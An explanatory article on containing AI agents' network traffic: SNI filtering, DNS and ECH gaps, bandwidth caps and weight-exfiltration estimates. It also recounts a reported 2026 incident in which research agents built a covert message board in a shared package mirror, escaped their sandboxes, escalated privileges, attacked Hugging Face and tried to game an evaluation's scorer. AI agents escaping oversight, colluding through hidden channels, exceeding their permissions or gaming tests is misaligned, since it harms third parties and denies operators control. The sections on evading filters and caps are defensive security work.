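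Vercel Sandbox, the cloud company Vercel's environment for running untrusted code, filters by SNI from outside the small virtual machine running the agent. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that the host redirects outgoing TCP connections and DNS queries to a firewall that code in the sandbox cannot modify. Before connecting to a server, the firewall checks the name against the permitted domains and the address against the permitted and denied ranges. It then passes ordinary connections through without decrypting them. Vercel chose this over a conventional web proxy because a web proxy breaks other protocols, including those used by the databases Redis and Postgres.

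Some traffic carries no SNI. Clients that connect to a bare IP address usually omit it. E2B, which also sells sandboxes for agents, blocks such TLS connections unless an address rule permits them. Postgres connections start in plain text and then switch to TLS, so Vercel's firewall has to handle that exchange before it can read a name. Unencrypted web requests name the site in the Host header. GitHub and E2B read that header, while Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* offers only address rules for such traffic.

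### Why the exit should look up the name itself

A hostile program could connect to the outside server's address and write the code host's name in the SNI. If the exit approved the name and then forwarded the connection to the address the program had chosen, it would deliver the stolen credentials.

The exit can prevent this by ignoring the address the program chose. It looks up the permitted name through a resolver the operator trusts and connects to the address it gets back, so the hostile program reaches the real code host. E2B's *Internet access* describes an exit that does this for web traffic. Programs in the sandbox still need an address to start a connection, but any public address works because the exit finds the server by name.

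If the DNS answer is genuine, the traffic goes to a server chosen by the owner of the permitted name. The agent's software can still check the server's certificate because the exit relays the encrypted session without decrypting it.

But the lookup does not determine which site on that server receives the request. The Host header also names the site, but it is inside the encrypted session, where the exit cannot see it. Vercel warns that a client can put a permitted name in the SNI and a different one in the Host header, which is called domain fronting. Many hosting providers reject the mismatch, but if one accepts it, the request may reach another customer's site on the same infrastructure. Vercel advises permitting narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Vercel can also force the Host header to match, but it has to terminate TLS to do so.

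The exit should also check the address that a permitted name resolves to. That address might be private, through an error or because the name's owner changed the record, and the exit may be able to reach internal systems that the agent cannot. Docker's proxy checks resolved addresses against a list of blocked ranges, which covers private networks and the cloud metadata services that can provide credentials. However, it skips this check for hosts that the user has explicitly allowed, so a permitted name that pointed to an internal machine could get through.

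### Pinning name lookups and blocking UDP

Name lookups need their own exit. The operator lets the agent send them to only one resolver and restricts which names it will look up. Without the restriction on names, lookups can still carry data out.

GitHub's firewall has the first of these controls. By default, it lets the agent query only Google's two public resolvers, which stops the agent from contacting an attacker's DNS server directly. But a public resolver forwards an unfamiliar query to the servers responsible for that name, and the attacker may run those servers. The sample Kubernetes policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* leaves the same gap. It limits outside connections to one model API but allows the agent to look up any name through the cluster's resolver.

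E2B leaves a wider gap by default. When a policy includes a domain name, E2B also permits all traffic to one of Google's public resolvers, not just DNS queries. Adding the resolver to the deny list does not block this traffic. The operator can replace it with other resolvers or use none, and E2B says it is safer for operators to run their own. Without a resolver, the operator lists the permitted names in a local file.

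Vercel applies the same list of domains to lookups and connections, except when a policy permits only address ranges. Code under such a policy can look up any name and send data out through those lookups, even if every permitted range is a private network.

A strict resolver resolves only the permitted names and refuses all other queries without forwarding them. Outside resolvers that accept encrypted queries need no special rule, because the exit already blocks any destination that isn't on the permitted list.

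The operator should also block the rest of UDP. HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, a protocol that carries the TLS handshake inside UDP packets. An exit could extract the SNI from these packets because any observer can compute the keys that protect the first ones, but E2B's domain filter doesn't support QUIC. GitHub's host rules and Docker's sandboxes block QUIC along with other UDP traffic. Most web clients then fall back to TCP, where the exit can read the SNI.

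### Encrypted Client Hello

Filtering by SNI becomes harder when the client encrypts that field with Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an extension by Rescorla and colleagues that is now a Proposed Standard. The client sends one ClientHello inside another. It encrypts the inner message, which names the real server, with a public key from the hosting provider. The outer message carries a public name that many sites share. According to Cloudflare's *ECH Protocol*, every site on the company's network that uses ECH appears to an observer as cloudflare-ech.com.

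The client needs the provider's key before the handshake starts, so it gets the key from DNS, in a type of record called HTTPS.

In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues found that 1.1 million of the 13.4 million domains they scanned, or 8.2 per cent, offered the extension in February 2025. Cloudflare ran 99.99 per cent of those. In Firefox data from April to September 2025, they found that about 180 million connections a day used the extension and more than 60 billion contained a dummy version. Browsers send the dummy so that networks cannot single out the real extension. An operator who blocked every handshake containing the extension would therefore block a great deal of ordinary traffic.

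These figures come from browsers, while a coding agent's traffic comes mostly from command-line tools and programming libraries. Several libraries already supported the extension when Hajda and colleagues surveyed them, but OpenSSL, one of the most widely used, did not. OpenSSL (2026) added support in version 4.0, released on 14 April. A month earlier, it reported that its developers had prototyped the feature with curl, a download tool that agents often use.

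Software may soon use the extension without anyone choosing it. *Don't be scared of HTTP RR and ECH* (Fortuna, 2026) presents Google's case for turning it on by default in networking libraries. Fortuna's team fetched pages from 10,000 popular domains with and without a dummy version of the extension. Only 26 domains behaved differently, and those differences disappeared on a second attempt. The team then tested 878 mobile networks and found three where only the attempt with the extension failed. Both attempts failed on another 201, so those networks provide no evidence. Because the tests used the dummy, they show that the extension rarely breaks ordinary connections, but not how networks treat hidden names.

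With a default-deny allowlist, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) mostly causes outages rather than leaks. If a client sends a dummy ECH extension, the exit can still read the real server name and applies the allowlist as usual. If a client uses ECH to hide the name, the exit can read only the provider's public name, which isn't on the list, so it refuses the connection. Someone who adds the public name to the list to fix the outage risks leaks. Adding cloudflare-ech.com in early 2025 would have allowed connections to more than a million sites.

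A better remedy is to keep the key from reaching the client, which then sends an ordinary SNI. Cloudflare recommends that the operator's resolver return an empty answer to queries for HTTPS records. Removing only the key from the record is riskier, because software that verifies DNS signatures may reject the altered record. Ullrich (2026) notes in *Encrypted Client Hello* that blocking these records also keeps clients from using QUIC. But the UDP block is still necessary, because a website can also advertise HTTP/3 in an ordinary HTTP response.

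The operator has to do this at the resolver because the protocol resists interference later. Under the IETF's standard, a client that has a key must not retry with the name exposed merely because its first attempt failed. (The IETF is the body that develops the internet's technical standards.)

The operator can also turn the extension off in the client software. Campling and colleagues list gaps in this approach, including programs that embed a TLS library without offering that setting and machines an attacker has already compromised. Hostile code can supply its own key, so neither a client setting nor an edited DNS answer will stop it from using the extension. The exit's allowlist still limits where the code can connect.

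A client configured to use an explicit proxy tells the proxy which server to connect to before TLS begins, so the extension does not hide that request. With either kind of exit, however, a permitted name can lead to a provider that also hosts other sites. The client can then request one of those sites in the encrypted part of its ClientHello, and the exit cannot detect the mismatch.

### The library upgrade under one policy

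The policy for the coding agent can be short. In this version, the host redirects TCP traffic to an exit that looks up domain names itself, and the operator runs the resolver.

| Traffic from the agent's environment | Action |
|---|---|
| TLS connection naming the model API or the code host | The exit looks up the name, checks that the address is public, and connects |
| TLS connection naming the package mirror | The exit connects to the mirror's fixed internal address |
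| Lookup of one of those three names | The resolver answers, but returns no HTTPS record |
| Lookup of any other name | The resolver refuses without forwarding the query |
| TLS connection with another name or no name | The exit resets it and logs it |
| Any other traffic, including QUIC | The host drops it |

When the agent is ready to open its pull request, its software gets the code host's address from the resolver and opens a connection to it, which the agent's host redirects to the exit. The exit accepts the connection, reads the code host's name in the ClientHello and finds it on the allowlist. It then looks up the name again, confirms that the address is public, connects to it and passes on the ClientHello. The code host returns its certificate, the agent's software verifies it, and the two set up an encrypted session that the exit cannot read.

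When the agent follows the instructions in the hostile issue, its software looks up the outside server's address, and the resolver refuses the query. If the agent runs a program that already contains the address, the host redirects the connection to the exit. The exit finds a name that isn't on the list and resets the connection before the outside server receives anything. If the program gives the code host's name instead, the exit connects it to the code host, where data could still leak through a public comment.

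### Defaults that reverse a policy

The same instruction can have opposite effects in different products, which matters to an operator who has to quarantine an agent quickly. In Vercel Sandbox, a policy that permits nothing blocks all outbound traffic, including DNS. In E2B, sending an empty policy to a running sandbox deletes every rule and restores the default of full internet access.

If an address is on both the allow list and the deny list, E2B permits it and Vercel denies it. An operator trying to quarantine an agent on E2B therefore can't block an address by adding it to the deny list if an existing rule allows it.

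Domain rules and address rules can also conflict within one policy. Vercel applies them independently, so a connection to a permitted address range is allowed even if its domain is not on the list. For example, a policy that lists three domains but also permits every address allows connections to the whole internet.

Docker's terminology is also misleading. Its sandbox documentation says that "allowlist mode", the default for new sandboxes, permits everything except listed destinations, while "denylist mode" blocks everything except listed ones. Tuttle says the known ways for code to escape a sandbox's network limits include empty allowlists that fail open and cases where the policy checker and the proxy interpret the same hostname differently.

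### Fixed exit addresses

Sending all of an agent's traffic out from one fixed IP address also gives the operator some control at the other end of a connection, because the receiving service can accept the agent's credentials only from that address. Forging the address is not enough to get around this, because the TCP handshake can't finish without the server's reply, which would go to the real exit.

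Configuring a service to accept a credential only from the exit's address limits the damage if the credential leaks. If a compromised agent posts its code-host token in a public comment, anyone who tries the token from another machine will fail because the request comes from the wrong address. The operator can also learn of the leak from the service's log of refused attempts. The restriction does not protect other stolen data, such as customer records, or stop the agent from misusing the token through the exit.

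Google offers a related control for its own cloud services. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes it as a perimeter that limits where data can flow even when a request carries valid credentials.

The exit's address must belong to the operator alone. If a sandbox provider sends many customers' traffic from one shared address, a service that trusts that address will accept a stolen token no matter which customer sends it. E2B lets customers route permitted traffic through a proxy they run, so it can leave from an address they control. The operator must also register any backup exit with the service in advance, or every agent behind the main exit will lose access if that exit fails.

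Giving each group of agents its own exit address makes quarantine easier. An operator can move a suspect agent to an exit whose address the code host doesn't accept, and the agent then loses access to the company's repositories even if that exit's allowlist contains a mistake. The other agents keep working. If all the agents shared one address, the code host couldn't block the suspect agent by address without blocking the rest.

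## Capping bandwidth and connection rates

The code host has to stay reachable for the library upgrade, but the operator can limit how much data passes through it. A cap works on encrypted traffic because encryption does not hide how many bytes leave or when connections open.

The usual tool is a token bucket, a rate limiter that permits a fixed burst and then a steady rate. The limiter starts with b tokens and removes one for each byte the agent sends. It adds r tokens per second, up to a maximum of b. When the tokens run out, the limiter either delays packets until it has more tokens or drops them, in which case TCP resends them at a slower pace.

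These rules set a ceiling on what can leave. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and over the next t seconds it gains at most rt more. Every byte uses up a token, so the number of bytes that can leave in t seconds is at most

b + rt

A file of S bytes, where S is larger than b, therefore takes at least (S − b)/r seconds to send. Encrypting the file, splitting it into parts or spreading it over many connections does not reduce this minimum as long as all the traffic draws on the same bucket.

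If the operator sets a burst of 1 MB and a rate of 10 kB per second, a 1 kB credential fits within the burst and leaves immediately. A 16 MB archive exceeds the burst by 15 MB, and the excess takes 25 minutes to send. The table also gives times for two larger thefts, including a terabyte of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Its last column assumes that 700 agents share the work, each with its own bucket.

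| What leaves | Size | One agent | 700 agents with separate caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential | 1 kB | At once | At once |
| An archive | 16 MB | 25 minutes | At once |
| A large file | 731 MB | 20 hours | 4 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 3.2 years | 40 hours |

OpenAI reports that its agents took the archive and the large file during a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

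A cap slows a theft, so its value depends on how soon someone intervenes. At these settings, an agent can send out 37 MB in an hour and 865 MB in a day. In the July intrusion, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came on 19 July. Over those eleven days, a single agent under this cap could have sent out about 9.5 GB.

An operator can also tighten an agent's cap as a mild quarantine when suspicion is too weak to justify cutting the agent off. With a burst of 10 kB and a rate of 1 kB per second, at most about 3.6 MB could leave during an hour's investigation. The tighter cap applies immediately to open connections because a rate limiter counts every packet, whereas a firewall may ignore open connections when its rules change.

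### Why the cap must cover the total

Separate caps do little against agents that cooperate, as the last column of the table shows. Together, 700 buckets permit a burst of 700 MB and a rate of 7 MB per second. Most of the 731 MB file leaves in the burst, and the remaining 31 MB takes about four seconds, while each agent stays within its own limit.

Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that in the same intrusion about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger attack, in which an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of a model. The paper classes this as a theft that could finish before anyone had time to respond.

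The operator therefore needs to cap the combined traffic at the authorised exit, where every agent's connections meet. If 700 agents shared one bucket with a 1 MB burst and a rate of 10 kB per second, they would take as long as a single agent to send the same amount of data. They would also get little work done, because each would average 14 bytes per second.

A practical shared cap lies between that figure and the sum of the separate caps, because agents rarely all send at full speed at once. If each were busy a tenth of the time, the group would need about 700 kB per second. At that rate, with a shared burst of 10 MB, the 731 MB file would take 17 minutes to send and the terabyte more than 16 days. These times are much longer than 4 seconds and 40 hours, but the protection is still far weaker than what the cap gives against one agent working alone.

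The separate caps remain useful beneath the shared one because, without them, one compromised agent could use up the whole allowance and stall the others.

The operator also has to decide what counts as one agent. If each new sandbox gets a full bucket, an agent that can restart its sandbox or launch more gets another 1 MB burst each time. Attaching the bucket to the job or the user account prevents this. An operator with several exits has to count their traffic together, since otherwise each exit adds its own allowance.

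### Limits on connections, destinations and total volume

A cap on bytes does little to stop scanning. The packet that opens a TCP connection is about 60 bytes, so the 1 MB burst covers more than 16,000 connection attempts. The model that scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets during Anthropic's evaluations could have sent all its opening packets within that burst.

The remedy dates from research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2001, worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread faster than people could respond. Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, noticed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it contacted recently. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), he proposed a limiter that keeps a short list of recent contacts. Connections to machines on the list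 go through at once, and others wait in a queue that releases about one per second.

A worm that tries 100 new machines a second would spread at a hundredth of its normal speed under this limit, while someone browsing the web would seldom notice a delay. The queue's rapid growth also reveals the infection. Jamie Twycross and Williamson built the limiter and added a rule that halts a program whose queue gets too long. They reported in *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (2003) that the limiter stopped a real copy of Nimda in under a second.

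The same limit would suit an agent that has to browse the open web, where an allowlist is impractical. At one new destination per second, a scan of 9,000 targets would take two and a half hours, compared with less than two minutes without a limit. The coding agent needs only three destinations, so its allowlist already blocks such a scan.

An operator can set four separate caps without decrypting anything:

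| Cap | What the operator counts | Harm it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Bytes per second | Fast theft of large files | Credentials and short messages |
| Connection rate | New connections per minute | Floods of connections to a permitted service | Any amount of data on one long connection |
| New destinations | Servers the agent has not contacted recently | Scanning, and malware that spreads itself | Misuse of a familiar server |
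| Total volume | Bytes per task or per day | Slow theft over a long period | Anything smaller than the allowance |

Connection Escrow, which holds each connection for a verdict, caps connection rates. Gopalakrishna gives each pod a token bucket in which a token permits one connection instead of one byte. Once the bucket is empty, the verifier refuses further connections, even to permitted destinations. In the test, a pod had a limit of two connections per minute, and the verifier refused its third. The cap is meant to restrain a compromised agent that makes a burst of connections, each of which looks acceptable by itself.

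Counting connections is a crude way to count actions, because modern web clients send many requests over one connection. A compromised agent could open a single connection to the code host and delete hundreds of files through it. An operator who leaves traffic encrypted cannot count those requests, so the code host or the software that runs the agent's tool calls has to limit them.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike builds such limits into the system that runs its own agents. Its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes quotas on tool calls, limits on the rate of requests to permitted destinations, and ceilings on parallel activity, running time and spending. When an agent reaches a ceiling, the system denies the action and records it. Only a person can raise the ceiling, and staff review agents that reach one repeatedly. The company acknowledges that these ceilings "bound volume, not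 intent", since a busy agent and a malicious one can produce the same numbers.

A cap on total volume makes up for the fact that a token bucket never stops refilling. If the library upgrade normally sends out 20 MB, the operator could cut it off at 50 MB. The 731 MB file could not leave under that cap however long the agent waited, but the 16 MB archive could.

### Setting a cap that ordinary work can tolerate

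The lowest usable cap depends on the agent's normal traffic. Many coding agents resend the whole conversation to the model with every request, and a long conversation can reach several hundred kilobytes. At 10 kB per second, a 400 kB request would take 40 seconds once the agent had used up its burst allowance, and the agent might make hundreds of such requests in one task.

Separate buckets for separate destinations ease this problem. The exit already matches each connection to a permitted server, so it can give the model API a generous allowance and the code host a small one, since a pull request for a library upgrade may contain only a few kilobytes of changes. The operator can measure traffic over a few weeks of ordinary tasks and set each cap a little above the busiest day's traffic. This works best for agents that do similar work every day, because when tasks vary, the busiest day may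 be many times the average.

Uploads and downloads need separate limits because a coding agent normally receives much more than it sends. If the 10 kB/s limit applied in both directions, a 100 MB package would take almost three hours to arrive. The operator can instead allow fast downloads from the package mirror and keep uploads slow. However, a very low upload cap will also slow downloads if the limiter counts the short acknowledgements that a machine sends to the server while downloading a file.

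An upload cap also protects only the data on the agent's side of the cap. In the July intrusion, the agents encrypted the 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded it to a public dataset. They downloaded the 731 MB file from somebody else's account. An upload cap would have slowed the first theft but hardly affected the second, which only a cap on the agents' downloads or on the owner's server could have delayed.

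Compression weakens any cap because the limiter counts bytes, not the information they carry. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that gzip, a standard compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. Language models can reduce familiar kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles, to about a tenth. If the 731 MB file were plain text, a tenfold reduction would cut its transfer time from 20 hours to 2. An operator who wants to protect source code or customer records should therefore base the cap on their compressed size.

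### Caps that protect model weights

Bandwidth caps protect model weights particularly well because the weights are large and an incomplete copy is worth much less than a complete one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where it keeps its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than most of the 100 or so other security controls the company added at the time.

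Anthropic aimed to reduce the limits over time, until even an intruder who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. It first had to establish how data was leaving its systems, which brought an early benefit by helping it detect and respond to intrusions. It also described the caps as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever becomes necessary. The report does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

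Setting such a limit is hard for a company with many users. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a service like ChatGPT sends out 3 TB of text a day, assuming 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages, or about 30 kB. The model in their example has 1.8 trillion parameters and occupies 3.6 TB, so a cap just high enough for ordinary text would let through a volume equal to the whole model in 29 hours.

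Compressing legitimate traffic allows a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues describe a method in which the sender and receiver run identical copies of a language model that predicts each next fragment of text. The sender uses very few bits for fragments to which the model assigns a high probability, and more for unlikely ones. In tests on real chat logs, tuning copies of the model to particular topics halved the size of the compressed output compared with the untuned model. The method is fragile because a tiny numerical difference between the sender's and receiver's copies can make the rest of a message unreadable.

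The same paper describes an extreme version of the idea, in which the most capable model sends only yes or no. A smaller model outside the protected environment drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, so the large model's replies total ten bits. With Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one, Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 per cent, depending on the test, of the problems it had first failed but a stronger model could solve.

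However, much of that gain did not come from Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku recovered 7.9 per cent of these problems with Opus's replies and 6.5 per cent when it answered its own questions. Opus also had access to the correct solutions when it replied, which it would not have in real use. A cap this tight looks unrealistic for an agent that has to write code.

A thief can compress a model's weights before sending them out. Developers compress models to make them run faster and need the result to work immediately, but Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They grouped the weights of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short table of typical values. This reduced the model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its original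 size. After retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5 for the original.

For a service like the one in the example, the two kinds of compression roughly cancel out. If the company compressed its text to a tenth of its size and lowered the cap to match, the uncompressed weights would take 12 days to exfiltrate, while weights compressed to a fourteenth of their size would take about 21 hours.

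How far weights can be compressed remains uncertain. When Brown and colleagues compressed the same model about 28-fold, its score fell to 48.4 per cent. A somewhat larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent after about 11-fold compression, although they gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suggest that a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, might tolerate 160-fold compression, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test its abilities.

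### Weights hidden in permitted output

A thief who replaced all of a service's output with stolen weights would be caught quickly, because no user would get an answer. Brown and colleagues therefore consider an intruder who controls the model's servers and hides the weights in replies to accounts that the intruder owns. Hiding data inside ordinary-looking messages is called steganography. They estimate the number of days the theft takes as

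T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts and assume that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. For the 3.6 TB model, those upper limits give the following times:

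| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is the least certain, since a 32-fold reduction is greater than the one that damaged the small Qwen model. The differences between the rows do not depend on compression. They suggest that generating images, speech and video on separate machines is an inexpensive precaution. The servers that hold the language model's weights then send out only text, so the operator can give them a much lower cap.

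Brown and colleagues also assume the company has a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day. At that rate, a thief would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing the six-month theft unnoticed, but almost no chance of finishing the 16-year one unnoticed. They acknowledge that the daily chance of detection would probably rise with the thief's activity, which would make the fastest thefts riskier than calculated here.

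A company can also reduce s, the share of output that can carry hidden data, by checking that its models wrote what its servers sent. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed a way to do this. A language model picks each fragment of text partly at random, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which fragment should have come next. Rounding sometimes causes slight differences between uncompromised servers, so the check scores how plausible each fragment is instead of requiring an exact match. An intruder who hides data has to choose fragments that the seed would not have produced, and these tend to score badly.

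In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check limited an intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. For a 1 TB model on a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, this raises the minimum time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200 days. An intruder who could first compress the weights to a fourteenth of their size could do it in about two weeks.

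The company can run the check without decrypting any network traffic, because its own servers produce the text and can pass it on for checking before TLS encrypts it. The operator of the coding agent cannot do the same, because it could not predict what an honest agent would have written in a pull request, and the agent's software encrypts the request before it reaches the exit.

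## Cutting a channel that coordinating agents share

Bandwidth caps do little to stop agents from passing short messages to one another. A firewall between the agents may not stop them either, because they can leave messages in a shared channel, such as a package mirror they are all allowed to use.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared place, first described in termites building a nest. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can coordinate this way even if nobody tells them to collaborate or mentions that they share a memory store. The study compares them with agents that have no store or only a private one, which separates the effect of sharing from the effect of having somewhere to keep notes.

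Agents can pass messages through any trace that other agents can see, not only through files, and many services record traces of ordinary use. For example, if a package mirror lists the packages it has fetched, each agent can see what the others requested, so an agent can send a message through its choice of packages. An agent with permission only to install packages may therefore be able to communicate with the others.

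### One store and 719,400 pairs

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 719,400 for 1,200 agents. An operator can block every direct link between them with a single default-deny rule, but if all the agents can read and write one store, every pair can still communicate through it. The store has only 1,200 connections, one per agent, and removing the store cuts this channel for all 719,400 pairs at once.

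Partial measures vary widely in effect. Cutting off half the agents leaves 600, which form 179,700 pairs, about a quarter of the original 719,400. Giving each group of ten agents its own store leaves 5,400 pairs, less than one per cent. If the agents can all reach a second store, removing the first leaves all 719,400 pairs.

### How OpenAI's package mirror became a message board

The figure of 1,200 comes from the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI traces the channel behind the intrusion to the spring, when it was training new research models in sandboxes. The company meant to isolate most of these agents from one another, and many of them from the internet. It gave them access to Artifactory, a commercial package mirror that it hosted itself, so that they could install software. The agents shared one set of credentials for the mirror, which could reach the internet to fetch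 packages.

On 8 May, an agent was given a task that needed online documents it could not open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and begun writing their own. The agents did not need a security flaw to do this, because their shared credentials already allowed them to write files.

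On 26 May, agents turned the mirror into a route to the internet by exploiting a request-forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. Notes on the board helped them do it. On 26 June, agents used a privilege-escalation flaw to make themselves administrators of the mirror. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands inside it, and shared commands and credentials on the board.

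In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a scan for open services). Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

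*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, notes that some of the agents' individual actions were not egregious. Writing a stray test file or asking for a missing one doesn't look like the start of an intrusion, which may help explain why nobody intervened.

### The rebuilt mirror

Late on 4 July, the agents used the mirror so heavily that it went down. Responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and the add-ons that ran commands. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 UTC on 6 July, they brought a rebuilt mirror online. They had stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the paths involved in the privilege-escalation flaw and reduced the kinds of request agents could make.

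The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of this channel as a side effect of repairing a compromised server. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant, although colleagues had identified the board eight days earlier.

Some of the repairs worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the internet through the mirror again. According to OpenAI, the first confirmed write to a new message board came at 16:01 that day, about 63 hours after the rebuilt mirror went online. This time the agents put their messages in directory names.

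Those 63 hours overstate how long the repair held, because the cybersecurity evaluations weren't running for much of that time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research staff member, examined transcripts that begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. Counting from then, the agents took about 19 hours to get around the repair.

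The 16:01 entry may have been an experiment by the agent that founded the main board. According to METR's timeline, that agent discovered at around 16:00 that it could create directories, and used one to ask for help at around 23:00. But by 17:00 other agents had started exchanging messages through a different part of the mirror, and the founder of the main board knew nothing about them. Agents had therefore found two replacements for the old board independently on the same day.

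After the rebuild, agents in separate sandboxes could still set up a board, because they shared a mirror where they could create directories without logging in. Many also still had a reason to, because they had tasks they could not complete. The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

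Wiping the mirror also could not undo what the models had learned in training. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI's later review found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit.

### How many agents took part

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and 700 in the attack. It also counted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small minority used the board.

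The count is well supported for that one board. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board and the transcripts of the 1,196 agents whose records mentioned its location. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of relevant activity. The total omits agents that used only other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the mirror, which METR found plausible but did not check closely.

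The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on what counted as taking part. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught some of the agents' errors and expect they missed others. Later papers that repeat the figures, including *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), take them from the published investigations and do not confirm them separately.

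METR found that the section of the mirror that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories by 20 July. Excluding the messages themselves, less than 5 per cent of these entries looked like they came from ordinary package downloads. OpenAI ran the mirror, so it could have checked the entries for signs of the board without decrypting traffic to anyone else's server.

### The attack on Hugging Face

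The board let all the agents use what one of them discovered. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them there. The next morning, an agent used a file-disclosure flaw to extract credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which soon appeared on the board too. Agents in other evaluations repeated the technique. That afternoon, an agent exploited a template-injection flaw to run commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that one server to administrator-level access across several clusters.

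In all, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private repositories. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and launched parts of the attack from it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records more than 17,000 events in the attack. The company cut the agents off on 13 July, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets it hosts. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

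METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on the evaluation and believed the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

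METR also believes that the agents together reached some goals that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The investigators cannot tell how much of the cooperation was useful and how much was a distraction.

### The shutdown of 20 July

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of the mirror's credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, took control of a machine that hosted the mirror and created a new administrator account.

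In a separate evaluation, agents running a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier attack in parts of the mirror's cache that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators without having to find a new flaw.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

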